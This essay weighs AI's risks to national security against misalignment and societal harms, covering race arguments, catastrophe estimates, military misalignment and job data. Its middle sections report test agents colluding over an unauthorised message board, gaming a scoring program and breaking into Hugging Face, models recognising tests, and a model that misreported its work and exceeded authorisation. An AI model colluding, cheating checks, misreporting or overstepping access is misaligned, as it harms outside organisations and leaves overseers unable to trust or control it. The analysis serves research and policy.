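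Step 4 goes further than Aschenbrenner. He concludes that the United States must win the race. He also thinks, judging by history, that the greatest threat AGI poses to human survival is people using it to invent new means of mass death.

Aschenbrenner's model for step 1 is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In a 100-hour ground war, it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligent AI did a century of military research in ten years, a country two or three years ahead would have a technological lead as large as the coalition's. Aschenbrenner believes this would be enough even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the nuclear power's submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

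Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disputes step 1 in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time, without ever having rehearsed it. If a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one will probably survive to hit a city. The defender could also adapt by hiding submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy can follow, or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

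Fearon has the better argument, since a president would want to be nearly certain of success before attacking. Step 1 is therefore probably false for nuclear powers, though Fearon accepts that they may need time to adapt. His argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. And as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a false belief in step 1 could still start a war.

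For step 2, Aschenbrenner points out that China can make adequate chips, has built roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal American algorithms. These facts, from 2024, show that China could race but not that it would choose to.

The evidence that competition makes developers less careful is fairly good. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods explain part of this change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found. His evidence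 is about companies competing for customers, though, and governments may behave differently.

The claim about war has less support. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Sarah Kreps thinks slow, secretive progress is more dangerous than fast progress, because rivals who can't see each other's abilities assume the worst. Researchers at RAND examined six ways that AI could cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression.

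Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, step 4 doesn't follow. When a company skips a month of testing and its model escapes control, the result is a misalignment disaster. Aschenbrenner himself argues that a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure its AI was safe, but a country two months ahead could not. Competition therefore increases the danger from misalignment as well as the danger of war, and the argument doesn't show that the danger of war increases more.

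### Estimates of catastrophe

Few people have published estimates covering all the main catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord did in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential) within 100 years. His figures are one person's judgement, and they predate the current generation of AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the same risks. It ended before ChatGPT came out.

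A year later, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Who estimated, and when | Loss and period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
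|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% (misaligned AI only) | 0.1% | 3% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
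| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

AI ranks first in every comparison except the superforecasters' estimates of mass death. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause mass death, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

These numbers are all weak evidence, and none reflects AI progress since 2023. Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when Grace and colleagues asked about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that match people in most professions, the median date moved by more than 69 years. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific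 American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event.

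To avoid guessing probabilities, a team at RAND asked what an AI would have to do to kill everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, described the answers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases.

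Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people. The Existential Risk Observatory objects, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry and could kill the remaining people over a very long time. This weakens Vermeer's point about isolated survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is a large part of what his team thought would be difficult.

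If extinction matters far more than any other loss, RAND's findings make nuclear war less important than its death toll suggests. The most serious security risk is then an engineered pathogen released by people, since the same pandemic would count as an alignment failure if a misaligned AI released the pathogen.

### Double counting

*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. A war that began in one of these ways could count as a nuclear catastrophe, a military AI catastrophe and perhaps a misalignment catastrophe.

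A hypothetical example shows how this affects a ranking. Of 1,000 ways the century could go, 100 end in catastrophe. In 45 of those, a misaligned AI causes the catastrophe without a war. In 25, a war causes it without a misaligned AI. In the other 30, a government at war rushes an AI into service and loses control of it. The risk would be 7.5% in a survey about AI (45 + 30 out of 1,000) and 5.5% in a survey about war (25 + 30 out of 1,000). These add up to 13%, although the true risk is 10%.

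If each catastrophe can go in only one category, the ranking depends on how the 30 mixed cases are labeled. War leads by 55 to 45 if they count as war, but misalignment leads by 75 to 25 if they count as misalignment. The label also matters little for prevention, because either keeping the peace or having a reliable way to control the AI would prevent these cases.

Ord's figures have this problem too. He gives nuclear war a risk of 1 in 1,000. He also treats great-power war as a cause of other catastrophes, since states at war take risks with dangerous technology, and guesses that it contributes more than one percentage point to the total risk, over ten times his figure for nuclear war. But much of that contribution is already counted in his figures for AI and engineered pandemics.

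The estimates for nuclear war also include wars that have nothing to do with AI. Premise 3 is about the risks that AI poses, so only the risk that AI adds should count. If AI accounted for a quarter of the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear war, its share would be 1%, which is less than their 2.1% estimate for AI.

Nobody knows how large that share is, or whether AI will raise the risk of nuclear war at all. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, before looking at the details, a tenfold fall in that risk might seem as likely as a tenfold rise. Equal odds of the two would still raise the expected risk about fivefold. If the risk is now 0.1% a year, it would become either 0.01% or 1%, and the average of those is 0.505%.

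### Extinction, mass death and injustice

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about which risk is largest. Take the superforecasters' figures, count extinction as 8 billion deaths, and count any smaller catastrophe as 800 million, about the minimum under the tournament's definition. The expected deaths are:

- AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + (2.1% − 0.38%) × 800 million = 44 million
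- Nuclear war: 0.07% × 8 billion + (4% − 0.07%) × 800 million = 37 million

By this rough measure, the two risks are about the same size. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would look at extinction alone and put AI far ahead, while someone who wants to avoid a disaster on the scale of a world war might put nuclear war first.

Counting deaths also leaves out losses that kill few people. A dictatorship kept in power by AI, which Aschenbrenner also fears, might cause fewer deaths than a short war, but the loss of freedom could last for centuries. Discrimination by hiring or welfare software is less dramatic, but it is already happening. Comparing it with a 1% chance of a war requires deciding how bad each is, which a better forecast of the war wouldn't settle.

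### The Manhattan Trap

Aschenbrenner moves from the size of the stakes to advice to race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that this advice defeats itself, and calls the problem the Manhattan Trap, after the American project to build the atomic bomb. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more dangerous it is to race for it:

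- China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded, which is also the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.
- Researchers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system.
- If the project succeeded and stayed under control, the few people who ran it would be more powerful than Congress, the courts and the army.

The essay describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. Suppose a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected score is 4*q* for holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score more than 4, so racing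 would be better whatever the rival did.

Even imperfect inspections could help by raising *q*. The essay's claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI development is less convincing, since both need huge data centres that look alike from outside.

Fearon's view weakens the Manhattan Trap, because a rival has less reason to attack if AI can't defeat its nuclear weapons. But a government then also has less reason to race. Either way, the Manhattan Trap is an objection to racing rather than to premise 3. It makes AI's dangers look larger, although one of the three it describes, loss of control, is misalignment.

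### Whose security?

Premise 3 doesn't specify whose losses count. Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that one state's efforts to make itself safer can make other states feel less safe.

Suppose two countries face a 1% chance of a war over the next decade that would kill 50 million people in each. The first country uses AI to build a missile shield that would reduce its deaths in such a war to 20 million. The second fears that its rival can now attack more safely and puts its missiles on high alert, which raises the chance of war to 2%. The first country's expected deaths fall from 500,000 to 400,000, so its defence ministry can call the shield a success, but the second country's rise from 500,000 to 1 million, and the total rises from 1 million to 1.4 million.

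The shield is good for one country's national security but bad for international security. A safety researcher who cares about deaths in every country should oppose it, even if she thinks war is the largest risk from AI.

Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead would make the world safer, because the United States could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He cites the agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which American power supported. But that agreement came after an arms race. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

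### How far the evidence supports premise 3

Premise 3 is unproven. If extinction is what matters, the published estimates are evidence against it, since they put the risk from AI well above the risk from nuclear war, and Ord's highest figure is specifically for misalignment. If mass death is what matters, nuclear war might come first, but only if one trusts the 2022 superforecasters and attributes most of the wars they had in mind to AI. There are no comparable estimates for injustice.

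The claim that AI's national-security risks are among the largest is easier to defend than the claim that they are larger than the other two. They could account for tens of millions of expected deaths, and a great-power war would make a misalignment disaster more likely. A forecasting panel could test the stronger claim fairly cheaply by estimating the risk of each catastrophe with and without advanced AI, and allowing a catastrophe to have more than one cause.

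## Does national security depend on alignment?

People who would put alignment first can accept that war and cyberattacks are among the largest dangers from AI. They argue that a state can't safely rely on a system whose goals it can't verify, so alignment research protects the state too. This could mean that alignment is necessary for security (a state that relies on misaligned AI isn't secure) or that it is sufficient (a state whose AI is aligned is secure). Good evidence supports a limited form of the first claim, but the second is false.

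### How misalignment differs from other faults

In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Engineers can trace an error like that through the program's rules. In *Off Target*, CNAS points out that neural networks consist of up to trillions of learned numbers instead of such rules.

A network can learn the wrong goal when it can meet the measure of success without doing the intended task. In one experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A network can also learn a goal that matches the right one only during training. One agent practised on obstacle courses where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent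 still went to the right-hand edge instead of to the coin.

Military training could go wrong in the same way. If exercises reward a system for destroying targets, and no exercise includes a neutral country or a nuclear threat, nothing in the exercises teaches the system that some victories aren't worth the escalation.

CNAS gives three reasons to distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability usually reduces ordinary errors, but it makes a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Tests can miss misalignment because the wrong goal may produce correct behaviour until conditions change. A misaligned system's errors also tend to compound. A supply program that is bad at forecasting sends too much fuel to one base and too little to another, while one that has learned to maximise completed deliveries might neglect every base that is hard to reach.

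Hostile tampering also differs from misalignment, although a tampered model can behave much like a misaligned one and many of the same tools detect both. Misalignment can come from ordinary training, with no enemy involved, so a defence ministry could vet every engineer and guard every server and still end up with a misaligned model.

### Where defence is most exposed

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use, partly because war is full of unfamiliar conditions. Developers have also mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while an intelligence service needs a model that keeps secrets, deceives enemies and helps to use force, but only with authorisation. Teaching a model when to deceive is harder than teaching it not to. CNAS acknowledges that few researchers have studied whether military settings make models misbehave more, so this part of the case is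 mostly inference.

CNAS worries most about two uses of AI, because a failure in either may be impossible to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to computers outside its operators' control, where they could no longer shut it down. A model that helps develop other models might pass its own misalignment on to them by producing biased training data or overlooking their faults.

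Tests are also becoming less informative because models increasingly recognise them. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

CNAS recommends that the US government:

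- hire alignment specialists, and add alignment to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates national-security risks in advanced models
- build test environments that closely imitate real military systems
- run exercises in which a team plays the part of a misaligned model, to see whether an agency's controls would contain it
- fund basic alignment research that companies neglect because they are competing on capability
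- develop cryptographic methods that let a company prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets
- buy models from at least two independent developers, and support outside evaluators

The exercises would be useful even if alignment research made no progress, because they assume the model is already misaligned. Proof of how a company trained a model could also help international security, since one country could use it to reassure another.

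CNAS also warns the government not to penalise models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions. Developers might respond by training models not to write those intentions down, and buyers would lose one of their best ways to detect them.

### Alignment as a military advantage

If distrust limits what armies can do with AI, the army with the most trustworthy AI has an advantage. CNAS expects the "decisive edge" to go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on.

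The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) replies to Aschenbrenner by comparing misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad and is just as likely to hurt its builders as their enemies. On this view, it wouldn't matter if China built a powerful but misaligned AI first.

Comparing a misaligned model to a missile that explodes on the launch pad is misleading in two ways. The missile is useless, but a model that goes wrong in one task out of 1,000 can still be very useful, so an army might gain a lot from a misaligned model before suffering a disaster. The damage may also spread beyond the country that built the model, since software can break into computers anywhere. American officials would therefore have good reason to care whether Chinese models were aligned, and perhaps to help with the alignment research.

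AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a commercial version of the argument. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment method, but companies adopted it largely because it made their products better. AE Studio compares alignment to the F-16, a light fighter aircraft. Military leaders first dismissed its design as naive, but air forces around the world later bought it. AE Studio also lists ten papers in which methods related to alignment improved performance.

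Several of those papers are about getting more accurate answers to mathematics or planning problems. They don't show that finding a hidden goal makes a model perform better, and hidden goals are a large part of what worries CNAS. Companies will probably pay for the kind of alignment that improves their products, so public money would do more good funding the kind that doesn't. AE Studio wants the government to fund neglected alignment research, which the firm does itself.

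### AI agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

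The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Much of this effort was pointless because most agents already had the answer they needed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They believed that the program would also check how they had got the answer, but the version OpenAI used didn't.

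OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, but its instructions don't seem to fully explain the intrusion, because some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one that acknowledged this in its reasoning and decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, as reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

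OpenAI identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The last should particularly worry an army, because such an agent is dangerous in the same way as a soldier who takes orders from any confident stranger. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to. Some agents refused to take part.

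OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it later found that the settings of the public ChatGPT could make this behaviour more than 100 times rarer. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about military use, because an army that wants a model to attack enemy networks has to remove some of the same safeguards and connect the model to other people's computers. The independent evidence is also limited. OpenAI restricted the investigation by METR and Redwood to one week in July and to the agents' behaviour, so they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them.

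Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed test environments that outside suppliers had set up incorrectly. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that followed its orders perfectly could also enter real systems during a military exercise if someone connected the exercise to the wrong network.

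### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after its tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

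According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. But persistence was also one of the causes of the attack on Hugging Face, so developers may find it hard to train a model that keeps trying but stops when it should.

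A commander needs a subordinate who stays within orders and reports honestly, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both. In March, CNAS predicted that alignment might replace capability as the main limit on the use of AI in national security, and six months later alignment was already limiting a commercial product.

### Is this a national-security problem yet?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company, didn't endanger a state. Later investigations found that OpenAI's agents had used similar techniques on United Nations and Australian government systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If agents from a Chinese company broke into a Pentagon network, American officials might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident.

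US senators already treat the problem as a security issue. A homeland-security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents do so much, so fast, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI to monitor other AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

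In November, two senators asked the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Their letter came during a week of technical failures that included a halt to American air travel. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) also notes that the country's top homeland-security official blamed the failures on ageing computers, not cyberattacks. So although misaligned agents have broken into real systems, including government ones, they haven't caused a national emergency.

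### Obedient systems and war

An aligned system does what its owner wants, which may include fighting a war. Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues that people can solve technical alignment, but that AI might still not have good effects. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, objects to the idea that any technical safety work is helpful in itself. Whether it helps depends on who uses it and for what. For example, someone could ask an obedient model to help build an unsafe one.

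Alignment also raises the question of whose intentions a model should follow. If a company forbids its model to kill without human approval and a general orders it to do so, the model can't obey both. CNAS says the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 stemmed partly from different views about reliability and alignment in military use.

CNAS gives "inappropriate whistleblowing" as an example of misalignment. Suppose a commander orders a massacre and the model reports him to the military police. The model is misaligned from his point of view, but most people would be glad it reported him. Researchers could instead build a model that puts the laws of war above its commander's orders. This would make atrocities harder, but the model would still fight a lawful war very efficiently.

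### Faster adoption

Better alignment could also lead armies to use AI more. CNAS argues that operators will give models wider access and more authority once they trust them. That would benefit armies, but it would give AI a larger role in decisions that could start a war.

A related problem is that alignment research can increase the danger before it reduces it. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to deploy before it is trustworthy. Suppose a planning model gives disastrous advice once in ten uses. An army won't use it, so it does no harm. If researchers reduce the rate to one in 10,000, the army might use the model 100,000 times a year and get disastrous advice ten times. At one in ten million, the same amount of use would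 lead to disastrous advice about once a century.

Critch argues more broadly that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner because companies use them to improve their products. He accepts that getting it sooner is sometimes safer, so the speedup isn't always an argument against the research.

How much alignment matters to national security depends on whether armies would wait for it to improve before deploying AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If officials act on this, they will deploy AI anyway, so better alignment will mostly make its use safer, and alignment will be less of a bottleneck to deployment than CNAS suggests. Whether armies would wait probably varies by task. An army might accept an imperfect model for sorting intelligence reports but not for firing missiles.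 In that case, better alignment would make the sorting safer and automated firing more likely.

### Aligned systems with rival owners

Suppose two countries claim the same island, and each tells its AI to secure it. Both systems understand their orders, stay within them and report honestly. The systems may still fight, because the countries want incompatible things.

Großmann puts the general point as "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems isn't necessarily aligned as a group. In one experiment that Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues tested models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Teams of these models met business goals better than single models did, but followed the principles less well. Großmann concedes that no such experiment has established that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the results could partly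 reflect faults the models already had. The example of the two countries and the island avoids this doubt because it assumes that each country's systems are aligned. The countries still need an agreement about the island, which further alignment research won't produce.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Perfect alignment would prevent some of the dangers that AI poses to states and leave others untouched.

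| Danger | What perfect alignment with the owner would do |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into systems that its operators never meant it to touch | Prevent it, if the operators describe the task correctly |
| A planning system ignores a limit set by its commander | Prevent it |
| An officer trusts advice that is wrong | Help a little, since an honest system can report its doubts but can still be mistaken |
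| A hostile state uses its own model for cyberattacks | Make the attacks more reliable |
| A rival strikes first because it fears faster targeting | Nothing, or make it more likely |
| Officials use AI to seize power | Make it easier, if the system obeys them above the law |

Alignment is therefore not sufficient for national security, and still less for international security. Whether it is necessary depends on how states use AI.

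The strict version, that a state can't rely on a system whose goals it can't verify, is too demanding, because it would mean that no state could ever rely on advanced AI. Großmann cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently powerful kind of system will meet an alignment requirement on every possible input. Some researchers hope to guarantee safety by combining a precise safety requirement with a mathematical model of the world, but Großmann replies that such guarantees are only as good as the requirement and the model. A good model of a war would be especially hard to build.

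States already rely on people whose goals they can't verify. They vet officers, limit what each one can do, and require two people for the most dangerous actions. They can restrict AI in similar ways. The results Großmann cites also don't rule out good evidence about a system with a narrow task.

However, these precautions work less well for AI than for people. If two officers each independently make a fatal misjudgement once in 1,000 decisions, both will make it on the same decision only once in a million. Two copies of one model may share a fault, so they could both fail close to once in 1,000 decisions. Using models from two developers would help if their faults differ. But agents can also influence each other, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

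A weaker version of the claim is more convincing: the more access and independence a state gives an AI system, the better the evidence that the system is aligned needs to be. A state that keeps AI on narrow tasks, with people checking the results, can be fairly secure without solving alignment. But it may not want to stay that cautious if it thinks its rivals are giving their systems more freedom.

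## What is the case for putting societal harms first?

An aligned AI system can still harm people whom its owner doesn't care about. For example, a hiring tool that follows its instructions perfectly may turn away good applicants. Some researchers would put such harms first for three separate reasons: the harms are measurable now, the people who suffer them often can't avoid them, and slow damage to institutions and skills could end in catastrophe.

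### Harms that researchers can measure

A 2023 essay in The Conversation calls for AI safety to begin by "acknowledging and addressing existing harms", and compares worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of hell is enough to justify belief in God. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. If they are right, problems such as inequality, discrimination and the decline of the free press matter much more than the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers.

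Researchers who work on present harms can also check whether their work helped. For example, a team that improves the software behind welfare decisions can count wrongful refusals before and after the change. Researchers trying to prevent a nuclear war may never learn whether they made any difference.

### People who can't avoid the harm

A job applicant can't choose whether an employer screens her with software, and usually can't see why it rejected her. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) give the example of Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked women down because the company had mostly hired men. They add that companies can use AI to infer people's health or political views from harmless-looking data.

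The people who choose research priorities seldom face these problems themselves. According to The Conversation's essay, women and marginalised groups have historically done much to expose the harms of technology but are poorly represented among alignment researchers. The essay argues that public debate and democratic institutions, rather than technologists, should set the rules for AI.

This is a good reason to give these groups more say, but it only weakly supports ranking societal harms above war, because civilians under bombardment have even less choice than job applicants.

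### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, they will need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If that revenue came from a few AI companies instead, the government could neglect its people and lose little. The companies could then use their wealth to influence the law, and each change would make the next one harder to resist.

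Stephen Casper also thinks institutions matter more than technical fixes. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he points out that nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, and the danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. He wants government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness to be the core priorities of AI safety. The same institutions would also deal with misuse and accidents, so this isn't quite a case for putting societal harms first.

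One commenter on Casper's post replied that alignment methods, like secure laboratories for dangerous viruses, are worth inventing even if some people don't use them. Casper agreed that such methods should exist, but thought the existing ones were more likely than not already good enough. The claim that they were good enough became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

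Narayanan and Kapoor's view also conflicts with the gradual disempowerment argument. Governments will still need workers if AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge of it. If AI replaces people in most jobs, it isn't a normal technology. So anyone who uses both arguments to put societal harms first has to explain which future they expect.

### Work

The best-known US evidence of harm to workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in that age group was therefore 19% lower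 in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it is not the share who lost their jobs to AI. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten would-be programmers become electricians instead. Exposed employment falls to 90 and other employment rises to 110, a gap of 18%, even though everyone has a job. In the payroll sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing those they had.

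Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work as a cause. Remote work probably isn't the whole explanation, since the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it.

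Results from Europe are mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000 (ABC Color, *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA*, 2026). Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%.

Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, couldn't confirm that AI had hurt the young disproportionately across the 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% among people under 30 (a relative drop of 11%) and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30 to 49 (13%), so firms were hiring less in general.

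Any effect of generative AI on the labor market should appear early in Norway, where 35% of workers used it at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe (AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*). Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, examined records of the country's whole workforce up to March 2025. They found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was small and could have been due to chance. When they repeated one of their analyses as if ChatGPT had been released earlier, they found a larger effect in most age groups than with the real release date, which suggests that part of the decline came from older trends.

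Exposure measures only what AI could do in a job, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked at who actually used it. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the results rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. Early-career jobs declined in exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline.

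The Norwegian and Danish data are too old to capture the latest American changes. But most of the American gap had opened by July 2025, so timing alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Even with records for millions of people, economists can't yet tell whether young people are losing jobs because of AI. Present harms can be hard to measure, though next year's payroll data could still show that some of these economists are wrong.

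### Dependence and lost skills

*Brainrot*, by Chalkidis and Søgaard, found only ten papers on threats to thinking or mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. None was about deskilling. Psychologists, doctors and education researchers do study these problems, so the neglect is mainly among people who build AI.

Some of the better studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard review are about learning. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with AI did better on data-science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills they had supposedly learned. In a study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were not significantly faster. The participants in these studies failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

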